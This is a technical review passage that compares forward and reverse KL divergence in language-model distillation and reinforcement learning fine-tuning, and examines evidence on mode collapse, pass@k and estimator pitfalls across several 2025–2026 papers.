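If reverse KL removes alternatives, the effect should be easiest to see where the teacher itself hesitates. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, using reverse KL on the student's own responses. They then had both models answer competition problems. The next-token entropy was at least 1.0 for 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8% of the student's. (An even choice among three tokens has an entropy of about 1.1.)

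Jin and colleagues attribute this result to the mode-seeking property of reverse KL, but this measurement includes no student trained with forward KL alone. Elsewhere in the paper, they compare forward and reverse KL using student-generated prefixes for both, and neither is clearly better on pass@8.

| Benchmark | Pass@8, forward KL | Pass@8, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 85.0% | 84.8% |
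| AMC23 | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| AIME24 | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| AIME25 | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Even this comparison may not isolate the effect of the KL direction. The reverse KL version uses an estimator based on a single sampled token per position, and it limits the size of each update. A forward KL loss doesn't need that estimator.

The researchers' method uses reverse KL at every position and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8. For this student, it raised pass@8 by an average of 2.4 points across six benchmarks. Adding forward KL at every position gave about the same pass@8 on the four benchmarks where they tried it, but lower accuracy per sample. They also tried an entropy bonus. It kept the student's entropy about as high as their method did but left the student further from the teacher at uncertain positions, which shows that a student can have high entropy and still spread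 its probability over the wrong alternatives.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, try to preserve uncertainty without any forward KL. They use the split of reverse KL into a part that fits the teacher and a part that rewards the student's entropy, and they give the two parts weights λ and 1 − λ. For a fixed prefix, the best student distribution is then proportional to

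p(v)^α, with α = λ/(1 − λ)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability of token v. Equal weights make α equal to 1 and give back the teacher. Any other weights change the target, even though the direction is still reverse.

Their method sets λ to 1 − H/ln V, where H is the teacher's entropy and V is the vocabulary size. This is meant to allow more uncertainty when H is high. But substituting it into the formula gives α = (ln V − H)/H. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a teacher entropy of 1, α is about 9.8, so two tokens with odds of 3 to 2 in the teacher would have odds of about 54 to 1 in the new target. The target is flatter than the teacher's distribution only if H exceeds about 5.4, the entropy of an even choice among 224 tokens, so at most positions the target is much sharper.

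Yet pass@8 on MATH-500 rose from 53.4% with ordinary reverse KL to 71.4% with this method, because accuracy per sample rose from 14.6% to 47.8%. At small k, pass@k can improve a lot while the target becomes narrower, so we should be careful about using it to measure diversity. Li and colleagues report no student trained with forward KL alone, so we can't use their results to compare the two directions.

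### Is the student too small?

Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, reply directly to Wu and colleagues. They accept that the two directions share an optimum in theory but argue that real students are often too small, and the vocabulary too large, to reach it. In their view, reverse KL then has an advantage because it concentrates on the likely tokens. They trained students on fixed text for 20 epochs, and the table shows average ROUGE-L over five benchmarks.

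| Teacher and student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5B to 120M | 16.7 | 19.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B to 340M | 19.6 | 20.5 | 1.0 |
| OPT, 6.7B to 1.3B | 20.9 | 21.1 | 0.2 |

Within the GPT-2 family, nearly tripling the student's size cut reverse KL's lead by more than half. Limited capacity could explain this, but so could limited training, since a larger student may also get closer to its teacher in 20 epochs. Zhao and colleagues' results show no sign that the size mismatch between student and teacher causes the loss of pass@k. Reverse KL lowered their 0.6-billion-parameter student's pass@k by an average of 1.4 points after 4,096-token training with either teacher, though both teachers were far larger than the student.

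The first row also repeats Wu and colleagues' GPT-2 comparison, with a different outcome. On the two larger benchmarks that both papers use, the forward KL scores agree to within 0.4 points, but Luong and colleagues' reverse KL scores are 3.2 and 4.6 points higher than Wu and colleagues'. Wu and colleagues found differences of only 1.3 and 0.1 points between the two directions on those benchmarks, so details of the training setup can evidently matter more than the direction of the KL.

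Luong and colleagues tested the effect of vocabulary size by fitting a single distribution in a toy simulation. By epoch 300, the two directions gave similar results with 1,000 possible tokens, but reverse KL was clearly ahead with 50,000. This is a difference in speed, so it supports Wu and colleagues' explanation, that training stops too soon, at least as much as it supports a limit on what the student can represent.

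Their analysis of overconfidence is more informative about imperfect matches. Pick one token, such as the next token in the training text, and let q_m and p_m be its probabilities under the student and the teacher. Let D be the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over all the other tokens, each rescaled to sum to one. Then

KL(q‖p) = KL between the two-way splits (q_m, 1 − q_m) and (p_m, 1 − p_m) + (1 − q_m) · D

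The last term shrinks as q_m grows, so the student can lower its loss by becoming more confident in the chosen token instead of fixing the mismatch among the other tokens. Luong and colleagues show that the loss keeps pushing q_m up even when it already equals p_m.

The push has a limit, which follows from their gradient formulas. If D stays fixed and the chosen token's logit can move freely, the slope reaches zero when

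log-odds of q_m = log-odds of p_m + D

Suppose the teacher gives the token a probability of 50%. A remaining mismatch of D = 1 on the other tokens raises the student's probability to 73%, and D = 2 raises it to 88%. Forward KL doesn't have this bias, because its slope for the token is zero when the two probabilities are equal, regardless of any mismatch on the other tokens. When the student matches the teacher on those tokens, D is zero and the bias of reverse KL disappears. So reverse KL can make a student overconfident to the extent that the student fails to match its teacher, whether from a lack of capacity or a lack of training.

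The students' confidence matches this prediction. It averaged 0.91 under reverse KL, higher than the teacher's, and 0.75 under forward KL. Since the training text was fixed, missing samples from the student can't explain the difference. The evidence on diversity is mixed. The share of distinct word pairs was 0.60 under reverse KL and about 0.76 under forward KL, but a measure of overlap between the generated texts was nearly the same for both.

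Luong and colleagues' remedy replaces the factor 1 − q_m with a constant, which removes the push on the chosen token and leaves the optimum unchanged. This improved ROUGE-L in all three teacher–student pairs, but it raised the share of distinct word pairs only from 0.60 to 0.62. That closes about a seventh of the gap to forward KL, so most of the gap must have another cause.

None of these comparisons uses a student as large as its teacher, which makes it hard to separate the effects of limited capacity from those of training. A student with the teacher's architecture but different starting weights could represent the teacher exactly. If it still lost variety under reverse KL after very long training, the cause would have to be the training process. If the two directions gave the same result, the students' small size would be a more likely explanation for the differences seen so far.

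## Experiments that swap the direction in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, researchers can swap the direction of the KL divergence in two places. It is easier to reverse the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference, but this also changes the target. They can also reverse the divergence between the policy and a fixed target, but only if they specify the target and train toward it explicitly.

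### Reversing the penalty

Wang and colleagues made an early attempt to change the penalty in 2023 with f-DPO. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on recorded pairs of preferred and rejected responses without sampling from the policy. f-DPO replaces the reverse KL in DPO's objective with other divergences, including forward KL, to try to keep responses more diverse.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, applied the same idea to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write SQL database queries, using problems from the BIRD benchmark. They then tested it on BIRD, on a second SQL benchmark called Spider, and on six mathematics benchmarks unrelated to the training. Their method is DPH-RL, and its forward KL version is DPH-F. The mathematics column below averages pass@k over the six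 benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

| Training | BIRD, single answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| No penalty (DAPO, a variant of GRPO) | 60.0% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL (DPH-F) | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

On the task the model trained for, the two directions gave almost the same pass@16, and both scored below the starting model. (With up to 256 attempts per problem, Li and colleagues report a clear lead for their methods.) The large differences were on Spider and mathematics, where forward KL preserved much more of the model's existing ability. Lambert had credited reverse KL with protecting this breadth across tasks.

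Forward KL again had the higher average pass@k when the training task was mathematics. Llama scored 54.4% with forward KL and 49.6% with reverse KL, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 70.4% and 68.0%. Both Qwen scores were higher than the 65.4% it had before this training.

The most direct evidence about modes comes from a smaller experiment. Li and colleagues built a starting model that answered SQL questions in five styles. After training it, they sampled 32 answers to each question and identified each answer's style from how it began. Most answers were in a single style after training with the reverse KL penalty, whereas the model trained with forward KL still used several.

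With equal rewards for correct answers, the optimal policy would keep all five styles, so a policy that uses only one is not optimal. The target therefore cannot be the cause of the collapse to one style, even though the collapse looks like textbook mode-seeking.

### Stored answers as well as a new direction

DPH-F differs from the reverse KL run in more than the direction. Before training, Li and colleagues sampled eight answers to each SQL problem from the starting model. Problems with at least six correct answers went into a "near-perfect" set of 2,248, and the other 6,710 formed an exploration set. On the exploration set, DPH-F maximizes reward with no penalty. On the near-perfect set, it trains the policy to imitate stored correct answers from the starting model. Each update combines 2,048 fresh responses with 256 stored ones.

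The reverse KL run had no stored answers, and its penalty applied to the policy's own responses on every problem. So besides the direction of the KL, the two runs differ in where the samples come from, which problems carry a penalty, and whether the reference's wrong answers count. Li and colleagues acknowledge that DPH-F is in effect a form of experience replay, in which a model keeps training on old examples to prevent forgetting. In the style experiment, stored answers in several styles would directly train the policy to keep producing those styles.

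They also ran a better-controlled comparison with three divergences that lie between reverse and forward KL, all using the stored answers. Pass@16 on BIRD was 69.1%, 69.8% and 70.4%, in order from the divergence nearest reverse KL to the one nearest forward KL, and 71.6% for forward KL itself. On Spider, it rose from 80.1% to 83.6% across the three, and was 85.7% for forward KL. Accuracy with a single answer barely changed on BIRD.

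Even these experiments don't separate the divergence's direction from its strength. All of the runs gave the divergence the same weight in the loss, but divergences closer to forward KL push harder to restore answers that the policy has lost. If a stored answer has fallen to a hundredth of its reference probability, then by the paper's formula, the divergence nearest forward KL pushes it back up about six times as hard as the one nearest reverse KL.

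Changing only the weight on the divergence can have a larger effect than that. Li and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Raising its weight from 0.01 to 0.2 increased pass@16 on BIRD from 68.1% to 72.4%. Using every problem both for exploration and for stored answers increased pass@16 to 76.6%, above the starting model's score, but single-answer accuracy fell from 62.8% to 57.4%. DPH-RL is good evidence that practicing on old correct answers protects pass@k, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the KL's direction.

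### A reverse KL penalty with a forward KL gradient

The reverse KL run has a further problem, which also affects many other GRPO experiments. GRPO usually estimates its penalty from samples. For a response y from the policy, the estimate is u − 1 − ln u, where u = π_ref(y)/π(y). This estimate is often called k3. Its average over the policy's responses is KL(π‖π_ref), because u averages to one, so papers describe the penalty as a reverse KL.

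But training uses the slope of the penalty, and software normally obtains it by differentiating the estimate. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that this gives the gradient of the opposite KL. With ∇ for the slope with respect to the policy's weights, the derivation takes two lines:

∇( u − 1 − ln u ) = (1 − u) · ∇ ln π(y)

Σ π(y) · (1 − u) · ∇ ln π(y) = −Σ π_ref(y) · ∇ ln π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

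The first line follows from ∇u = −u · ∇ ln π(y). In the second, the 1 contributes nothing, because π(y) · ∇ ln π(y) is just ∇π(y) and the probabilities always sum to one. In the other term, π(y) · u equals π_ref(y). What remains is the gradient of forward KL. (Tang and Munos use the labels the other way round and call this one the reverse KL.)

An estimate can have the right average but the wrong slope because the policy affects both the value assigned to each response and how often each response appears. Differentiating the estimate on a fixed batch captures only the first effect. For the simplest estimate, ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the resulting slope averages to zero, so differentiating it adds noise but no penalty.

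Tang and Munos found the problem in the published pseudocode for GRPO and in open-source libraries such as TRL. In a typical derivation, *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) describes k3 as an unbiased estimate of the KL and then differentiates it to get the GRPO gradient. One fix is to differentiate half the squared log-ratio instead, which is a biased estimate of reverse KL but has the correct gradient on average. Both *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) and *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) use this version.

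The mistake changes which policy training converges to. In a small simulation by Tang and Munos, a policy trained with the differentiated k3 estimate converged to the optimum for a forward penalty, not to the reward-tilted target. In the earlier example where B earns slightly more than A, a policy trained this way at β = 0.05 would favor B, although the intended objective favors A. The usual argument about reinforcement learning and modes also doesn't apply to such a run, because it assumes the objective is a reverse KL to the reward-tilted target.

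For language models the result is a hybrid. GRPO applies the estimate to each token, at prefixes that the policy wrote. On average this gives the gradient of next-token forward KLs at those prefixes, the same combination as in Zhao and colleagues' distillation runs with student-written text and forward KL. A true forward KL between whole responses would use prefixes from the reference. Tang and Munos point out that the hybrid is not the gradient of any divergence between the two distributions over responses. (The derivation also assumes samples from the current policy, whereas practical systems often use samples from a slightly older one.)

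Li and colleagues write that their reverse KL run follows the standard GRPO implementation. If that includes the k3 estimator, both sides of their comparison used forward KL gradients, one on the policy's own samples and the other on stored samples from the reference. The policy would then have collapsed to one style even though the penalty's gradient favored covering all five.

An example makes this less surprising. Suppose the reference gives a style half the probability and the policy gives it one in a million. On average, the k3 gradient pushes that style up as strongly as forward KL should, but that push comes entirely from the one sample in a million that has the style, where u is 500,000. A batch without the style provides almost no push, and when the style does appear, the enormous gradient is likely to exceed the limits developers set on update size. A forward KL gradient can restore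 a lost mode only if the samples include that mode, as the stored answers in DPH-F do.

### A comparison in favor of reverse KL

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a flaw in GRPO's penalty. An early token affects which tokens come later, so its penalty should reflect their KL as well as its own. For each token, the paper's method, FRPO, adds up the penalty over the rest of the response and subtracts the total from that token's weight in training. FRPO doesn't differentiate the penalty, so the reversal described above does not occur in the same way.

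One experiment compared forward and reverse KL penalties by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems. Both penalties used a k3 estimate on the policy's own samples. The table shows pass@16 with and without a baseline, which is an average subtracted from the penalty to make training less noisy.

| Benchmark | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Forward KL, with baseline | Reverse KL, with baseline |
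|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.6% | 84.8% | 75.2% | 68.3% |
| AIME24 | 22.3% | 32.2% | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| AIME25 | 18.9% | 11.8% | 10.5% | 19.9% |
| AMC23 | 70.6% | 79.2% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.1% | 58.6% | 52.5% | 54.1% |
| MinervaMath | 46.4% | 48.0% | 46.9% | 47.8% |
| Average | 47.8% | 52.4% | 46.4% | 47.9% |

Without a baseline, reverse KL did better on five of the six benchmarks and averaged 4.6 points higher across all six. The rule of thumb predicts the opposite for a measure that allows sixteen attempts. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept the policy's entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. That is a guess, but it fits Jin and colleagues' finding in distillation that a model can have high entropy and still spread its probability over the wrong alternatives.

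I would not put much weight on the size of the gap, though.

Adding the baseline, which should mainly reduce noise, lowered reverse KL's MATH500 score by 16.5 points, far more than switching the direction did. With the baseline, forward KL scored higher on MATH500, and the average gap shrank to 1.5 points.

The paper's main experiments may also compare the two directions, though unintentionally. Some runs use GRPO's ordinary penalty, which has a forward KL gradient if it is the usual k3 estimator, and others use FRPO's default penalty, which is a true reverse KL. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, pass@16 averaged 61.8% with the ordinary penalty and 72.6% with FRPO. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it was slightly higher with the ordinary penalty, at 68.3% compared with 66.6%. FRPO also changes how the penalty is shared among tokens, so these results don't isolate the effect of direction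 either. But they do show that a correctly implemented reverse KL penalty need not lower pass@16, which was higher than the starting model's in all these runs.

### One target and a range of divergences

Kruszewski and colleagues avoid most of these problems by fixing the target. In all their α-DPG runs, the target is the filtered reference, and only the divergence changes. They use a family with a parameter α, where α = 0 gives forward KL and α approaching 1 gives reverse KL. (Minka's α runs the other way.)

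Training samples responses from the current policy and gives each one a weight:

( p(y)/π(y) )^(1−α) − 1

Here p is the filtered reference. An incorrect response has p(y) = 0 and gets a weight of −1. For correct responses, the weight depends on how the policy's probability compares with the target's. For example, the policy might produce one correct proof a quarter as often as the target would and another four times as often. At α = 0, the powers in the formula are 4 and 0.25, so the first proof counts sixteen times as much as the second. At α = 0.5, the powers are 2 and 0.5. At α = 0.999, both are within 0.2% of 1, and training no longer distinguishes between the two proofs.

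Near α = 1, common proofs therefore become more likely relative to rare ones, just as the probabilities of equally good answers drift apart in the earlier calculation. At α = 0, dividing by π(y) cancels the advantage of being common, so the average update to each response depends on its probability in the target.

The researchers trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets software check them. They took about 10,000 solvable problems and set aside 200 for testing. Each run had 200 updates with 512 proofs per update. The last column below gives the entropy of the lemmas in the model's proof attempts, which measures their variety.

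| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Entropy of lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| α = 0.75 | 64.8% | 86.5% | 3.68 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α = 0.99 | 70.6% | 82.5% | 2.74 |
| α = 0.999 (near reverse KL) | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
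| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |

From α = 0 to α = 0.999, pass@1 rises by about 10 points and pass@256 falls by 6.5 points, or 13 of the 200 test problems. Pass@256 declines unevenly. It is still 86.0% at α = 0.96 but 81.5% at α = 0.97, so differences of a few problems between neighboring runs mean little. The entropy of lemmas falls more steadily, although it also includes failed attempts.

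This is the strongest evidence that the direction matters in practice. The target keeps every correct proof in its original proportion, so it cannot cause their loss. Unlike the small students in distillation, the policy is the same size as the reference and starts as a copy of it. All samples come from the policy, so the forward KL run does not benefit from stored answers. Even so, the runs near reverse KL finished below the starting model on pass@256, while the forward KL run finished above it.

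This result is consistent with the theorem that both directions share an optimum, because no run came close to that optimum. The filtered reference is always correct, while the best of these policies solved about 72% of test problems on the first attempt. Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity comes from the divergence, as gradient descent approximates the target within a restricted family. The experiment can't separate the effect of the restricted family from that of unfinished training. The researchers suggest a test that starts near forward KL and raises α gradually. If the final policy kept more coverage than one trained at high α throughout, the path of training would be at least part of the cause.

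The forward end of the range is also only approximate, because the researchers cap the weight at 10. Without a cap, training is unstable for α of about 0.5 or less, since the ratio p/π can be huge when the policy rarely produces a correct proof. With the cap, at α = 0, a proof that the policy produces a thousandth as often as the target would gets the same weight as one it produces an eleventh as often. True forward KL would give the rarer proof much more weight, but its updates would be noisier. These results all come from one model and one kind of task, so they may not carry over to others.

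### Reward maximization at the reverse end

Reverse KL to the filtered reference is infinite for any policy that sometimes makes mistakes, so the experiment can approach α = 1 but never reach it. Kruszewski and colleagues show what happens on the way. Let a be the share of the policy's responses that are correct. Their divergence splits into two parts:

D = (1 − a^α) / ( α(1 − α) ) + a^α · D_correct

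The first part penalizes wrong answers. The second, D_correct, is the same divergence computed between the target and only the policy's correct responses, so it measures how far the proportions of those responses are from the target's. As α approaches 1, the first part grows without limit while the second stays finite. At α = 0.999, one more percentage point of accuracy lowers the first part by about 10, while dropping nine tenths of the target's proofs raises the second by at most 2.3. The objective at this α is almost pure reward maximization, which explains why the results are so close to those of GRPO with β = 0.

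When α is near 1, multiplying the formula by 1 − α gives roughly the error rate plus (1 − α) times the reverse KL among correct responses, so 1 − α plays much the same role as β. Going from α = 0.9 to α = 0.999 therefore resembles lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 while keeping reverse KL throughout. Nine of the 13 problems disappear over that range. Much of the lost coverage may thus come from a weaker pull toward the target's proportions, and less of it from the direction of the KL.

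The GRPO runs support the same conclusion. Raising β from 0 to 0.1 increased pass@256 from 81.0% to 87.0%, a gain of 12 problems, but lowered pass@1 by about 9 points. Both scores are within about a point of the forward KL run's. However, if the run with β = 0.1 used the usual k3 estimate, its penalty also had a forward KL gradient.

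## Experiments that change the target and keep the direction

If reverse KL caused mode collapse regardless of the target, changing only the reward or β could not prevent it. If such a change does prevent collapse, that is evidence that the direction of the KL alone isn't enough to cause it. But it doesn't prove that the old target caused the collapse, because the new target may be easier to reach or may offset a problem in training.

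### How MARA flattens the target

GX-Chen and colleagues derived Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) from the log-odds formula. It changes only the rewards, in three steps for each batch of responses from the policy:

1. Set a threshold τ for a good response. With a verifiable reward, this can be a reward of 1. With a learned reward model, it can be an upper percentile of the rewards in the batch.
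2. Among the good responses, pick the one with the highest probability under the reference. This is the anchor, z.
3. Keep the reward of every response below the threshold, and give every good response y the reward R(z) + β · ( ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) ).

The bonus is zero for the anchor and grows as the response becomes less likely under the reference. Because the anchor is the most likely good response, the bonus is never negative, so a good response always gets a higher reward than a bad one.

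Putting the new reward R̄ into the formula for the reward-tilted target gives, for every good response,

π_ref(y) · exp( R̄(y)/β ) = π_ref(z) · exp( R(z)/β )

The right-hand side doesn't depend on y, so the target gives all good responses the same probability. In the earlier example with equal rewards and β = 0.1, A is the anchor and B's reward rises to 1.27. The target then gives A and B a probability of about 50% each, and the wrong answer C about one part in 73,000.

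For a good response, MARA's new reward minus the usual KL penalty equals a constant minus β · ln π(y). MARA therefore replaces the pull toward the reference model with an entropy bonus for good responses only. An ordinary entropy bonus also favors rare nonsense, but MARA still applies the usual KL penalty to it.

The proof of flatness covers only the reverse penalty. The formula for the forward penalty's target implies that the same bonus would give B about 75% and A about 22%, which is still far broader than the original target. However, GX-Chen and colleagues report equal shares under both penalties in their simulation.

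A more serious limitation for language models is that the target gives each acceptable response equal probability, while a mode is a group of responses. If there are 1,000 acceptable ways to write up one solution method and 10 ways to write up another, the first method gets 99% of the target's probability. And if the check covers only the final answer, a rambling response that happens to end correctly gets as much probability as a clean solution.

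Long responses also get large bonuses. Suppose the anchor has 300 tokens and another correct response has 500, with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token in both. The longer response gets a bonus of 0.1 at β = 0.001, but 10 at β = 0.1, which is ten times the reward for being correct. When responses involve long reasoning, MARA may work best if β is small or training stops well before the optimum.

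### One or two

GX-Chen and colleagues' simplest test with a language model avoids most of these complications. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and to answer in a fixed format. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and any other answer earned 0. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds.

With the ordinary reward, all but one of the runs in this task collapsed to a single answer, and switching between the reverse and forward penalties did not prevent it. With MARA, which changes the reward, many runs learned to produce both numbers about equally often while still learning the format. MARA gave more diverse answers than the ordinary reward under both penalties, at similar levels of correctness.

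It is less clear that the original target caused the collapse. Because the rewards are equal, that target keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues say that 1 was the more likely answer, but they don't give the ratio in the text. The target alone would produce a 2 in fewer than one in a hundred correct answers only if the starting model favored 1 by more than 99 to 1.

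The results also show more directly that training contributed. Most of the collapsed runs ended on 1, which implies that some ended on 2. But all the runs started from the same model, so their targets had the same ratio. If the targets had nearly all their probability on 1, they can't explain the runs that ended on 2, and if they were more balanced, they can't explain the collapse to either number. At least some of the runs must have ended far from their optimum.

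Training could turn a mild preference in the starting model into something that looks like complete collapse. As an invented example, suppose the starting model answers "1" in 40% of its responses, "2" in 10%, and something invalid in the other half. The target's odds of "1" over "2" are then 4 to 1. In the earlier calculation with exact gradients and no penalty, the trained model's odds would reach about 30 to 1 when 1% of responses are still invalid, and about 93 to 1 at 0.1%. At that point "2" would make up about 1% of responses, compared with about 20% in the target.

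However, exact gradients would never make a run end on 2, because they always favor the more common answer. The runs that ended on 2 must have depended on something the calculation leaves out, such as chance differences between small batches or the effects of shared weights.

The same calculation suggests another reason why MARA's target might be easier to hold than the original one. As long as the policy makes mistakes, reward alone widens any gap between the probabilities of two correct answers. This pushes the policy away from a target with odds of 4 to 1, but has almost no effect near the equal shares that MARA targets.

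MARA still has to move the policy to this target. With these starting numbers and β = 0.1, the bonus for a 2 is 0.14, but the first update would raise the logit of 1 about three times as fast as the logit of 2. The odds of 1 over 2 would rise before they fell, and at β = 0.001 the effect that lowers them would be a hundred times weaker. One would therefore expect MARA to fail more often at small β. GX-Chen and colleagues describe near-equal shares in many runs, but not all.

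### Chat and molecules

The other two trials are closer to practical use, but their results are weaker. For the chat task, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English conversations, using a learned reward model. They sampled ten responses to each test prompt and scored them with a different reward model. The baselines were GRPO and RLOO, both policy-gradient methods.

| Model | Training reward | Test reward | N-gram diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
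|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

(N-gram diversity measures variety in short word sequences, semantic diversity measures differences in meaning using text embeddings, and the last column estimates how many of the ten responses are really different.)

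MARA is built on an RLOO-style algorithm, so RLOO is the natural comparison. With the reverse penalty, MARA had higher n-gram diversity than RLOO but slightly lower semantic diversity. It gave 0.26 more distinct answers than RLOO, a gain of about one standard error. With the forward penalty, MARA gave 0.74 more distinct answers than RLOO, but this version changed the penalty as well as the reward. All the trained models, including both versions of MARA, had lower semantic diversity than the starting model.

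Whether ordinary training reduced diversity also depends on the measure. N-gram diversity rose under GRPO and RLOO, semantic diversity fell, and the number of distinct answers barely changed.

In the drug discovery experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues compared MARA with REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method, using a chemical language model that generated molecules as text strings. The reward combined predicted binding to a target protein with drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. Each method could evaluate 10,000 molecules, and the main measure was the number of different molecules that scored above a threshold. They did five runs for each setting.

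| Task | Threshold | Molecules found, REINVENT | Molecules found, MARA | Circles, REINVENT | Circles, MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834* | 67* | 59 |
| SYNTH | 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 7 | 6 |
| ALL-AMIDE | 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 35 | 36 |
| ALL-AMIDE | 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235* | 8 | 8 |

(An asterisk marks a significant advantage. ALL-AMIDE allows only one type of chemical reaction. "Circles" measures how widely the molecules are spread over different chemical structures.)

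MARA found 4% to 12% more molecules than REINVENT in all four settings, and two of these differences were significant. In both tasks, it also needed significantly fewer evaluations to find its first hundred molecules at the higher threshold. The only significant difference in structural spread was in REINVENT's favor. MARA made the search somewhat more productive, but there is no clear evidence that it explored more kinds of molecules.

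Even the gain in productivity depends on the parameter σ, which scales the reward relative to the pretrained model and so plays a role similar to 1/β. The table uses σ = 128. At σ = 256, MARA found fewer molecules than REINVENT in three of the four settings. Doubling σ to 256 also raised REINVENT's yield in the last row from 1,098 to 1,488, a much bigger gain than switching to MARA gave at σ = 128.

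GX-Chen and colleagues write on their project page that MARA "improves diversity with no loss in quality, exactly as the theory predicts". The results on the 1-or-2 task fit that description well, but the chat and molecule results only partly support it.

### Equal rewards and the strength of the penalty

With equal rewards, the target keeps the starting model's proportions among correct answers at every β, so a change in those proportions must come from something else. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, introduced a diversity measure that depends only on those proportions. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has problems with several valid solutions in five domains, and an automatic check identifies both whether a response is correct and which solution it uses. If q_c is the share of correct responses that use solution c, the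 measure is

1 − Σ q_c²

This is the chance that two correct responses use different solutions. For the 15 to 1 split between A and B, it is 0.12. Unlike pass@k, it does not rise just because the model becomes more accurate.

For a given prompt, the starting model and its reward-tilted target therefore have the same diversity by this measure. If diversity falls, the policy has moved away from its target. (This doesn't apply at β = 0, where there is no single target.)

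d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms in each of the five domains, and diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the Python domain, the starting model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way, and after one type of training this number was as low as 22. They attribute the concentration to optimization and say that binary rewards alone don't favor it. That conflicts with the claim of GX-Chen and colleagues that equal verifiable rewards lead to collapse by construction.

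The algebra supports d'Aliberti and colleagues here, but their measurements test it imperfectly. The test problems were not in the training set, so the training objective doesn't directly set a target for them. The measure also includes only problems with a minimum number of correct responses, so it may cover different problems after training than before.

A larger β should hold the policy closer to the mix of correct answers it started with, which helps only if that mix is broad. How much accuracy is lost depends on how often the starting model is right. At β = 0.3, the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/0.3), or about 28. If the starting model solves a problem half the time, the target's success rate would be 97%, but if it solves the problem 1% of the time, the target's rate would be only 22%. At β = 0.1, that 22% would rise to 99.6%.

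Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, found a trade-off of this kind between variety and accuracy in a one-layer transformer. They trained it to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes, with a reward of 1 for any valid path. Without a KL penalty, the model's paths became less varied throughout training, even after it had reached 100% accuracy on the training problems. A penalty preserved variety but sometimes lowered accuracy.

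The decline after perfect accuracy occurs because Wang and colleagues' basic method doesn't subtract the average reward. Every valid path that the policy samples is reinforced again, even when all the paths are valid, so chance differences between batches can accumulate until some paths disappear. The earlier calculation does subtract the average, so two equally good answers stop drifting apart once there are no wrong answers. Since the objective doesn't favor any valid path over another, the loss of paths comes from training.

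### When a right-or-wrong reward ranks solution methods

A verifiable reward can still produce something like graded rewards if one solution method is more reliable than another. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) consider strategies, roughly solution methods, that each have a fixed average reward. They prove that if the gap between the highest and second-highest average rewards is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts almost all its probability on the best strategy. This holds for a reverse KL penalty and for a symmetric alternative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

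Suppose the starting model uses two methods equally often, and the first is correct 90% of the time and the second 80%. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy that can only choose between the methods favors the first by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. But the reward-tilted target over individual responses splits the methods about 53% to 47%, because it removes each method's wrong responses and keeps the right ones, so the second method loses only a little of its share.

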